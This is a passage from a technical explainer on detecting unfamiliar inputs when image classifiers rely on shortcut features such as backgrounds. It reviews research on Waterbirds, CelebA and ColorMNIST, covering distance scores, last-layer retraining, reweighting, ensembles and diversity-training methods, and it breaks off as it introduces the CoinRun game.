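The Mahalanobis distance avoids this particular problem because it divides by the spread of familiar inputs. If the standard deviation of shape among landbirds is 0.5 before the tenfold shrinking, it is 0.05 afterwards, and the duck is four standard deviations from the average landbird either way. With only two features, a deviation that large would be easy to detect.

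But real networks have hundreds of features, and variation in the others can hide the difference, as it did in the earlier example with 100 features. Suppose there are 512 independent features and the duck differs from the landbirds by two standard deviations in one of them. The expected squared distance from the landbird average is 512 for a landbird and 516 for the duck, with a standard deviation of about 32 for both. The AUROC for separating them by this distance is only 0.535, compared with 0.86 using the one relevant feature alone. If the duck differs by four standard deviations, the AUROC with all 512 features is 0.64. Reaching 0.90 would take a difference of almost eight standard deviations.

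### Why training favors the background

The calculation does not show which of these features a network would learn. Experiments on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on simple rules, suggest that a network could realistically learn features that keep only the background. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one of its datasets, each input has 50 numbers, and each number alone predicts the label perfectly. The first number needs one threshold to separate the classes, while each of the other 49 needs four.

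After training, the researchers replaced the simple feature with values from randomly chosen examples, and the predictions became no better than guessing. Replacing all 49 complex features the same way left the logits essentially unchanged. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing from the training data. They relied on the simple feature even when it was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right.

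Shah and colleagues found the same with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. These networks treated a truck under a zero, the counterpart of the duck in the forest, just like a car under a zero. Shah and colleagues note that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may therefore miss such a shift. Ensembles didn't help on their datasets, because the combined prediction still didn't use any of the complex features.

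The training loss partly explains this. With two classes, each example pushes on the logits with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct class. This is 0.5 when the network is guessing and 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Once the network reaches 99% confidence from the background alone, the push toward also using the shape is 50 times weaker than at the start.

In photographs, the background's size may matter as much as its simplicity in explaining why a network learns it first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated inputs from two underlying features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. When both features were right 90%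 of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. If the factor was large enough, they relied more on the larger feature even when it was less predictive. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units showed it, and deeper networks showed it more strongly.

In an image version of the test, the colors of a circle and a square indicated the class, and a ResNet-18 favored whichever feature covered more pixels. With a size ratio of 4, it did so even when the larger object's color predicted the class less reliably. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why classifiers use backgrounds instead of the typically smaller objects in front of them.

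The same imbalance affects distances between images. Suppose the bird covers a tenth of the picture, and changing either the bird or the background changes each of its pixels by the same amount. The background then contributes nine times as much as the bird to the squared distance, so changing it moves the image three times as far. Even a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would therefore keep the shape at a third of the background's scale, which gives the duck in the worked example a mean of −0.75 and a variance of 0.36.

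Networks can also represent one feature much more weakly than another when they need both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two questions about the same 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks answered both perfectly on new data. But in the last hidden layer, the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one, and the two directions with the most variance reflected only the easy answer. The easy answer's share of the variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it. Much smaller changes to the features were enough to flip the hard answer than the easy one, as one would expect if the hard answer were the shrunken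 shape in the worked example.

The effect depends on the architecture and the task. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to classify the color, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. Networks without residual connections represented color most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though color was still easier to learn. When the images had several objects and each question had two possible answers, the differences mostly disappeared by the last hidden layer. The features were statistically independent in training and the networks answered questions about each one separately, so they had to learn them all. A bird classifier that can get the right answer from the background alone is under less pressure to represent shape strongly.

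The shape can also be a noisier guide than the background, which makes it more likely that shape adds only a small difference among many features. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features contain more noise than the shortcut. Birds fly, swim, turn away from the camera and hide behind leaves, so a feature that tracks their shape varies a lot within each class. A duck may therefore be only two standard deviations from the average landbird in that feature, even if most people would recognize it at once.

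In an experiment in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's availability, measured from the network's training behavior, was higher when the shortcut agreed with the true label more often. The shape is therefore likely to be hardest to learn when the background always agrees with the label in training.

### Retraining only the last layer

There is good evidence, however, that networks often learn the intended feature even when they rely on the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that differed in how often the bird matched its background. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

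When bird and background always agreed in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain gray. A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5% on the same pictures. The first network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, but the original backgrounds were overriding what it had learned.

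They also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the shortcut. Under perfect agreement, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, and accuracy on backgrounds without birds was 92.7%. These results are similar to those for the original task, as expected, because with perfect agreement the two tasks have the same correct answers for every training picture. The similarity suggests that the network used both the bird and the background. The logits support this, because they were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and for the background alone. For a duck in a forest, the two contributions partly cancel, much as in the worked example with equal scales.

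If the features contain the shape, correcting the classifier may require only a new output layer. Kirichenko and colleagues keep the hidden layers, discard the output layer and train a new one on a small set that contains equal numbers of every combination. They call this *deep feature reweighting*. It improved worst-group accuracy on four standard datasets:

| Task | Shortcut | Standard training | New last layer |
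|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird (Waterbirds) | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair color (CelebA) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Does one sentence contradict another? (MultiNLI) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Is a comment toxic? (CivilComments) | mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, this was slightly better than the 91.4% reached by a leading method that uses group labels to train the whole network. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the new layer benefited less from the background.

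A distance-based detector may still miss the problem even though this method succeeds. In the worked example with the shape shrunk tenfold, a new linear layer can multiply the shape by 10 and ignore the background, whereas a distance uses the features at their existing scale. The new layer also needs labeled examples in which bird and background disagree, and training data in which they always agree contains none.

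Networks do not always retain the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or a one on top and a harder picture of another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle below. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new output layer recovered the answer from the features for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images, the recovery worked well for all three.

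A control experiment weakens the result for perfect agreement. The researchers trained a network on the top halves alone, then fitted a new output layer for the bottom halves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, this was about as good as for a network trained on both halves. Features learned for one purpose can evidently serve another by chance, so being able to read off the shape does not prove that the network learned it from the training labels. The ResNet-50 for Waterbirds was also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have already given it features for birds.

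Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining can improve worst-group accuracy on medical data but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on texture suggest a similar limit. Given an image whose shape indicates one class and whose texture indicates another, an ImageNet classifier chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. The last layer therefore often accounts for only part of a network's reliance on shortcuts.

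### A new background or a conflict?

If the network keeps both features at equal scale, the duck in the forest has high variance, but the user learns only that the input is far from the training data. A duck on a frozen pond can be equally far away for a different reason. Its shape and background both indicate a waterbird, but the ice is new. If ice is a third feature, with a value of 0 in all training pictures and 2 in this one, the input is at (+1, +1, 2). Its distance to the waterbird training point is 2, the same as for the duck in the forest.

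| Input | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Duck in a forest: shape and background conflict | 0 | 0.96 |
| Duck on a frozen pond: shape and background agree | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The frozen pond, a harmless change, produces slightly more variance than the forest picture, in which shape and background conflict. The classifier should respond to them differently. The frozen pond is a covariate shift, and the classifier could safely have answered "waterbird". The forest picture is ambiguous because the training data don't determine whether the label depends on the bird or its surroundings.

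To tell the two ducks apart, a detector would have to compare shape and background separately. The duck in the forest has the shape of a waterbird and the background of a landbird, while the duck on the ice matches the waterbirds in both and has something extra. This comparison is easy when shape and background are two labeled numbers. In a real network, the features have no labels, and shape and background may both affect hundreds of them.

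Labeling one example does not remove the uncertainty about the rule either. Suppose we label the duck in the forest "waterbird" and add it to the Gaussian process's training data. A person would reasonably conclude that the label depends on the bird, so a sparrow over a lake should be a landbird. In the model, the sparrow is at (−1, +1), far from the duck, so its predicted mean changes only from 0 to −0.02 and its variance is still 0.96. The model's uncertainty depends on how near an input is to labeled examples, not on which of the two rules explains them.

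A better detector would not solve this problem. Paplhám and colleagues show that even the density ratio, the best possible score for OOD detection, does not depend on the loss from the classifier's mistakes. This holds whether the unfamiliar inputs come from a new class, a corruption or a new setting. Detecting a conflict between features therefore requires knowledge of the task as well as the distribution of inputs.

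### An error that all the models share

Ensembles and Bayesian methods take a different approach. They ask how much the predictions of plausible models vary, so in principle they could detect the conflict if some models used the shape and others the background. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out the models' shared error. For predictions of a number with squared loss, the expected error at an input has three parts:

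$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $f$ is the true average outcome, $\hat f$ is the prediction of a trained model, $\bar f$ is the average prediction over many training runs, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Both bias and variance come from not knowing $f$, so both belong to epistemic uncertainty. A method that compares models with one another can estimate only the variance, because measuring the bias would require knowing $f$.

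Suppose the label depends on the bird, so the correct value for the duck in the forest is +1. A model that uses the background predicts −1, and a model that uses the shape predicts +1. If a share $q$ of the models use the shape, the variance is $4q(1-q)$ and the bias term is $4(1-q)^2$. These add up to an expected error of $4(1-q)$, of which the variance is a share $q$. If one model in ten uses the shape, the expected error is 3.6 and the variance is 0.36. If none does, the expected error is at its maximum of 4, but the variance, which serves as the uncertainty estimate, is 0.

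Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a regression on one input. In part of the input's range, the target changes quickly and has almost no noise. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, prevented the ensemble from recovering the target there. The networks made much the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed small. The error appeared as noise, and the ensemble greatly overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty. The bird problem lacks even this indirect sign because both rules fit every training picture perfectly, leaving no errors that could look like noise.

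They also argue that ensembles capture only part of the variance, because all members learn from the same data and so don't reflect how predictions would change with a different training set. On the regression problem, they trained networks on 20 freshly generated datasets, with 10 random starts for each, and found more variation than a ten-network ensemble showed. For the bird classifier, fresh datasets would not reveal the problem, because shape and background would agree in all of them.

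Distance-based methods don't need several models to disagree, so they can flag the duck when the features keep its shape at a sufficient scale. Jiménez and colleagues note that distance from the training data tends to be larger where predictions are unreliable, but that these methods don't account for systematic bias either. The researchers regard methods that train a second model to predict the first one's errors as robust to bias. But the second model needs errors to learn from, and when shape and background agree perfectly, a network that relies on the background makes no errors on held-out pictures from the same source.

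For safety-critical uses, they advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assessing bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. For the bird classifier, the held-out data would have to include ducks away from water or sparrows over lakes, so a developer has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background before the test can reveal it.

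## Waterbirds: novelty detection when the background predicts the label

Ming and colleagues (AAAI 2022) tested whether a shortcut in the training data makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Their most difficult inputs are photographs of lakes and forests with no birds in them. Unlike the duck in the forest, these scenes have no correct label.

### Empty lakes and forests

Ming and colleagues model an image as $x=\tau(z_{\text{inv}},z_e)$, where the function $\tau$ turns two kinds of features into pixels. The *invariant features* $z_{\text{inv}}$, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, depend on the class. The *environmental features* $z_e$, such as a water scene, depend on the setting. A *spurious OOD* input, such as the empty lake, has a new class but a familiar setting, while a *non-spurious OOD* input, such as a cat indoors, is new in both respects. A waterbird on land counts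 as in-distribution because its class and setting both occur in training.

They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds with different values of $r$, the share of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land. At $r=0.5$ the background doesn't predict the label, and at $r=0.9$ it matches the label in 90% of images. The spurious OOD images were land and water scenes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. According to *ExMap* (2024), the Waterbirds backgrounds also come from Places. An empty scene therefore differs from a training image mainly in having no bird pasted onto it. The non-spurious images were house numbers (SVHN) and two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN.

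The strangeness score was the *energy*, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. It is low when at least one logit is large. It ranks inputs in the same order as the Dempster–Shafer score used with SNGP, because both are decreasing functions of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The table gives FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

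| Unfamiliar images | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The empty scenes are the hardest to detect at every value of $r$. Their rise from 59.9% to 74.4% is weaker evidence than it appears that a stronger shortcut makes them harder to detect. Each figure is an average over four training runs, and the standard deviation for empty scenes is 12 to 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the rise. The effect is clearer on the unrelated images, where the average FPR95 rises from 19% to 51%. Even at $r=0.5$, where there is no shortcut to learn, the detector accepts most of the empty scenes, so much of the difficulty must come from the familiar backgrounds.

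The predicted labels show more directly that the networks use the background. On average, they classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. This reliance would be hard to detect from accuracy on familiar pictures, which was 96.9% at $r=0.5$ and 94.7% at $r=0.9$.

### Bald men and colored digits

Ming and colleagues repeated the test with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The classifier had to tell gray hair from other hair. In training, 82.9% of the people with gray hair were men and 82.9% of the others were women, so the classifier could use gender as a shortcut. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, who had no hair to classify. The networks classified 86.5% of them as gray-haired. FPR95 was 71% for the bald men and 14% on average for the unrelated images. Reducing the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.7 only lowered FPR95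 for the bald men to 70%.

The third dataset, ColorMNIST, contains the digits 0 and 1 on colored backgrounds. In the correlated versions, most zeros were on red or purple and most ones on green or pink. The spurious OOD images showed other digits on the same four colors. FPR95 was 5.4% when the colors were unrelated to the digits, 13.5% when 70% of the digits had one of their usual colors, and 30.5% when 90% did. This rise is much larger than the variation between runs. It is the best evidence that the correlation itself makes spurious OOD inputs harder to detect, although ColorMNIST is the most artificial of the three datasets.

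### Where distances between features help

These results all use the logits, which depend directly on how the classifier uses the shortcut. Ming and colleagues also tried feature-based scores, including the Mahalanobis score and a *Gram* score, which checks whether the products of pairs of channels are within the range seen in training. The table gives FPR95 for spurious and non-spurious OOD images, with a strong shortcut in each training set ($r=0.7$ for Waterbirds).

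| Score | Waterbirds, spurious | Waterbirds, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious | ColorMNIST, spurious | ColorMNIST, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% | 43.0% | 3.2% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 30.5% | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% | 15.0% | 0.04% |
| Gram | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 0.05% |

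On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score accepts fewer than 1% of unrelated images but about 70% of empty scenes. Testing it only on unrelated images such as house numbers would miss this failure. Feature-based scores help with spurious OOD inputs on ColorMNIST, where the Gram score accepts a tenth as many as softmax confidence does, but on CelebA they don't beat the energy score at this threshold.

A plot of the CelebA features suggests why bald men are hard to detect as novel. People with gray hair and people with other hair form two clusters, and men and women mix within each. Bald men lie between the clusters and partly overlap them, while unrelated images lie far from both.

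The Mahalanobis results also depend on which layers supply the features. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) point out that Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers, which requires examples of OOD data for tuning. When Zhang and Ranganath used only the last hidden layer, detection performance changed little with the strength of the shortcut but was poor throughout. On Waterbirds it could be worse than that of logit-based scores even when the shortcut was strong. They also found that results on Waterbirds vary with the random seed used to generate the dataset, which is another reason to treat differences of a few percentage points with caution.

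### High confidence from the background alone

Ming and colleagues also prove that a spurious OOD input can receive any level of confidence. They assume two classes, waterbirds ($y=1$) and landbirds ($y=-1$), with a share $\eta$ of waterbirds. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$. The environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which differ between environments. An environment could be a region where somebody collected photographs.

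One might hope to remove the shortcut by requiring a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment. The first step of the proof shows that this does not work. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, there is a direction $p$ of length 1 and a positive number $\beta$ such that

$$\frac{p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}=\beta\quad\text{for every environment } e.$$

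Suppose water's color indicates waterbirds in one region, with $\mu_1=(2,0)$, its texture indicates them in another, with $\mu_2=(0,1)$, and both variances are 1. Half the color value plus the texture value has a mean of 1 for waterbirds in both regions. Rescaling the weights of this combination to length 1 gives $p=(0.45,0.89)$ and $\beta=0.89$. Because the combination is equally informative in both regions, a classifier that uses it meets the requirement, even though it still relies on the background.

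Now take an input whose invariant features reveal nothing about the class, because they are perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The classifier's probability for "waterbird" is then

$$P(y=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(2\beta\,p\cdot z_e+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}}.$$

The bird has disappeared from the formula. To get any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, it is enough to choose a background with

$$p\cdot z_e=\frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}.$$

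With equally common classes and $\beta=1$, a background value of 2.3 gives 99%.

The theorem shows only that such inputs exist. Any linear classifier with some weight on an unbounded feature can reach any confidence if that feature is large enough. Whether an ordinary lake is enough depends on how well the background separates the classes. If the two classes' average backgrounds are $d$ standard deviations apart along $p$, a typical water scene has a logit gap of $d^2/2$, which gives a confidence of 62% for $d=1$ and 98.9% for $d=3$. A perfect shortcut is therefore the worst case, since even an average lake then produces near certainty.

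Training may also produce a classifier that makes little use of the bird. Ming and colleagues use a related lemma from earlier work, which shows that with equally common classes, a classifier based only on the background has a lower error than the best classifier based only on the bird whenever $\beta\sigma_e>\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$. This condition holds when the background separates the classes more widely, relative to its variation, than the bird does.

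The theorem concerns predicted probabilities, not distances. If the invariant features of an empty scene are zero, the scene is still $\lVert\mu_{\text{inv}}\rVert/\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ standard deviations from the average waterbird. A distance score could detect this difference if the network keeps the invariant features and variation in the other features does not hide it. The high FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds suggests that at least one of these conditions often fails.

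### No direct test on waterbirds in forests

How a distance score responds to an empty lake is weak evidence of how it responds to a duck in a forest, which the standard benchmarks do not measure. They treat every combination of a known class and a known background as familiar, so a detector that flags ducks in forests scores worse. Suppose 10% of the familiar test pictures show minority combinations such as ducks in forests, and a detector ranks those pictures as the strangest. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar pictures must then accept half of the minority pictures.

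Nobody appears to have reported how well a distance or density score separates waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. The closest evidence comes from methods that search a training set for minority combinations of bird and background to correct the classifier.

Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, treat these examples as outliers within their class. They deliberately train a network to rely on the shortcut, then fit a separate anomaly detector to the features of each class. A waterbird on land is unusual for a waterbird, so the waterbird detector can pick it out. But Pastore and colleagues expect the features of such examples to overlap mainly with those of other classes, because the network misclassifies them. The method therefore needs the label to select the right detector. A new photograph given to a deployed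 classifier has no label, so a duck whose features resemble those of an ordinary landbird would not be flagged.

They also explain that they need a deliberately biased network because ordinary training soon memorizes the few minority examples, whose features then stop standing out from the rest of their class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also warns that networks with many parameters may memorize examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Memorization can place the features of the training set's forest ducks among those of other waterbirds without doing the same for new forest ducks.

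Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, prove when a minority example lies closer to the wrong class. In their model the feature vector is $(Ba,\,y,\,\delta)$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $a=\pm1$ is the shortcut, $B$ is the shortcut's scale and $\delta$ is random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The average waterbird is then at $\big((2\rho-1)B,\,1,\,0\big)$ and the average landbird at the opposite point. Noise adds equally to both distances, so it does not affect which average is closer. Comparing the two distances shows that every minority example lies closer to the other class's average if

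$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

At $\rho=0.95$, the level in the standard Waterbirds training set, this holds once $B$ exceeds 1.05, meaning the shortcut is more than about 5% larger than the intended feature.

Ignoring noise, with $B=1.5$ the duck in the forest is 2.0 units from the average landbird and 2.85 from the average waterbird, so a detector that compares each input with its nearest class average would compare the duck with landbirds. An ordinary landbird is only 0.15 units from the landbird average, so the duck would stand out if there were no other features. With 100 noise features of standard deviation 1, however, the AUROC for telling the duck from ordinary landbirds by distance falls to about 0.58. This simplified model suggests that a detector can miss the duck even when the features fully preserve its shape.

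### Breaking the link during training

Some training methods try to stop the classifier from relying on the background. Ming and colleagues tested five that are meant to produce classifiers that work equally well in different environments. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, these methods gave AUROCs between 0.811 and 0.829 for detecting empty scenes, compared with 0.810 for ordinary training. The standard deviations between runs were 0.035 or more, so none of the methods clearly helped. The results on CelebA were similar.

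Zhang and Ranganath attribute this partly to how the experiments defined the environments. If all pictures with water backgrounds form one environment and all pictures with land backgrounds another, the two share no backgrounds, so predicting well in one does not restrict the predictions in the other. One of the five methods, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples. Ming and colleagues describe its groups as combinations of class and background, but according to Zhang and Ranganath, Ming and colleagues based most of their training methods on software that allows only groups defined by background. Grouping by background alone leaves the link between background and label unchanged.

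Their own method gives each training picture the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $z$ is the background. Suppose a training set has 450 waterbirds on water, 50 waterbirds on land, 50 landbirds on water and 450 landbirds on land. A waterbird on water then has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each of the four groups now counts as 250 pictures, and the background no longer predicts the label. On Waterbirds at $r=0.7$, this raised the AUROC of the energy score on empty scenes from 0.821 to 0.869, with a standard error of about 0.016 on each figure. The gain is about two standard errors of the difference, so it is moderate evidence. Reweighting also improved detection based on logits on the other two datasets, without making it worse on unrelated images.

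Reweighting corrects the logits, but the features may still contain information about the background. For distance-based scores, Zhang and Ranganath therefore penalize information about the background in the combination of features and label. They apply the penalty to the reweighted data because background and label are correlated in the original data, so removing information about the background would also remove information about the bird. The penalty generally improved the Mahalanobis score, but not on ColorMNIST, and on CelebA with the stronger shortcut the results varied too much to judge.

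Both steps require the developer to know what the shortcut is. The developer doesn't have to label every background, because using the outer border of each picture as a stand-in worked about as well on Waterbirds. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which introduced the approach that Zhang and Ranganath build on, uses a similar stand-in for chest X-rays, treating the parts of the image outside the lungs as irrelevant to pneumonia. It also explains that the developer can't learn what the shortcut is from a single distribution, because the relationship between the label and the rest of the picture is fixed there and the data can't show which part of that relationship could change.

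The method also needs some examples of every combination. At $r=0.9$ the 50 waterbirds on land can be weighted to count as 250, but at $r=1$ there are none to reweight. When the method works, it should also help with the duck in the forest, because a classifier that ignores the background can label the duck correctly. Zhang and Ranganath found that networks that classified better when the link between background and label changed also detected empty scenes better from their logits.

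### Features from a network that never saw the shortcut

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPROD, which avoids training a network on the biased data. SPROD computes features with a pretrained network and rescales them to length 1. It first represents each class by its average and classifies the training pictures by the nearest average. Waterbirds misclassified as landbirds then get their own average. After reassigning each picture once to the nearest average within its class, SPROD uses a new picture's distance to the nearest average of any class as its strangeness score.

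The SPROD paper compares the method with 11 other scores on five datasets with spurious OOD images. The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods. *Nearest neighbors* uses the distance to the closest training examples instead of to class averages.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbors | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | scenes without birds | 0.623 | 0.902 | 0.986 | 0.988 |
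| CelebA | bald men | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.545 | 0.616 |
| UrbanCars | city or country scenes without cars | 0.385 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.974 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | two animals left out of training | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.797 | 0.821 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | objects that accompany a class, such as bird feeders | 0.831 | 0.584 | 0.774 | 0.853 |

Detecting empty scenes is nearly solved here, whereas the scores in Ming and colleagues' experiments missed most of them. The pretrained features are a likely reason. Zohrabi and colleagues found that training the network further on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. A network trained on a thousand kinds of object has features that respond to birds, and fine-tuning on two classes that the background already separates can weaken them. Network size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller ResNet-18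 did not do much worse than the ResNet-50 in the table.

The success on Waterbirds does not carry over to other datasets. Nearest neighbors detects empty scenes almost perfectly, but it is barely better than chance on the bald men in CelebA. Zohrabi and colleagues note that CelebA has many wrong labels, which may partly explain this. The Mahalanobis score is far better than softmax confidence on the two-class datasets with artificial backgrounds and far worse on the two datasets with many classes. On UrbanCars, softmax confidence is worse than random guessing, so the classifier tends to be more confident about a street without a car than about a car.

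SPROD is designed to treat waterbirds on land as familiar by giving them their own average. This can be the best outcome for a new duck in a forest, because its nearest average belongs to the waterbirds and the prediction is correct. But SPROD computes this average from misclassified training examples. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, no such examples exist, and the duck may be closest to the landbird average.

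### Ensembles that share the shortcut

Members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same shortcut, as Shah and colleagues' experiments showed, because starting from different random weights does not make a network less likely to learn it.

The results of Ming and colleagues suggest a limit on how often two networks would disagree on empty scenes. If each classifies 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, each gives a different answer for only 6.1%, so they can disagree on at most 12.2%. The limit is 38.6% for land scenes, where the networks rely on the background less consistently. An ensemble might still express some doubt through differences in confidence, but its members would give the same wrong label for most of the empty water scenes.

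### Training models to disagree

Two methods from 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate* and *Agree to Disagree*, produce the missing disagreement deliberately. They train several predictors to fit the same labeled data while giving different answers on a second set of unlabeled inputs. *Agree to Disagree* trains the models one after another. With two classes, it adds to the second model's loss the term

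$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

for each unlabeled input, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for "waterbird".

Suppose the first model relies on the background and gives the duck in the forest a 5% probability of being a waterbird. The term is 2.35 if the second model also gives 5%, and 0.10 if it gives 95%. The second model must still label the training pictures correctly, so it cannot just reverse the first model's answers. It can meet both requirements by using the bird's shape. The two models then agree on every training picture but disagree on the duck. Their average prediction for the duck is 50%, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which about 0.71 bits come from their disagreement.

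This disagreement distinguishes cases that distance treats alike. For example, the two models may agree on the duck on the frozen pond. A single label can also resolve their disagreement on more than one picture. If somebody labels the duck in the forest "waterbird", the model that uses the background is wrong, and the other model can be trusted on a sparrow over a lake too. *Diversify and Disambiguate* has a similar second stage, which uses a small amount of extra supervision to select one of the predictors.

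The two methods measure disagreement differently. *Diversify and Disambiguate* minimizes the mutual information between the predictors' answers on the unlabeled inputs, so that one answer doesn't help predict the other. If all four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the unlabeled pictures, a predictor based on shape and one based on background agree on half of them. Their answers are still statistically independent, which fully satisfies this objective. The disagreement term in *Agree to Disagree* also penalizes agreement on ducks on ponds, where the training labels require the models to agree. It therefore suits unlabeled sets in which the bird and background conflict in most pictures.

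Unlike reweighting, neither method requires the developer to name the shortcut or to have labeled examples of ducks in forests. However, some of the unlabeled pictures must contain conflicting features. If they all show ducks on ponds and sparrows in forests, the models cannot disagree on them without also getting training pictures wrong. If they show only unrelated objects, the second model can satisfy the objective with any property that separates them, such as brightness, and may never use the bird's shape. Two predictors may also be too few when there are several shortcuts, as in UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object indicate the type of car. Photographs that users submit after deployment can provide suitable pictures, but the first ducks in forests will then reach the classifier before anyone has trained the second model on them.

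## CoinRun: a game-playing agent that does not notice the coin has moved

A program that plays a game can rely on a shortcut, just as an image classifier can. In *reinforcement learning*, the program, called an *agent*, takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that tend to lead to reward more likely. The agent's network works like an image classifier, but it takes the current screen as input and gives softmax probabilities for actions instead of classes. The agent draws its next action from these probabilities. Softmax confidence, entropy and distances between features can therefore serve as warning signs for agents too.

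### The coin at the right end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching the obstacles. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train agents on as many different ones as they need.

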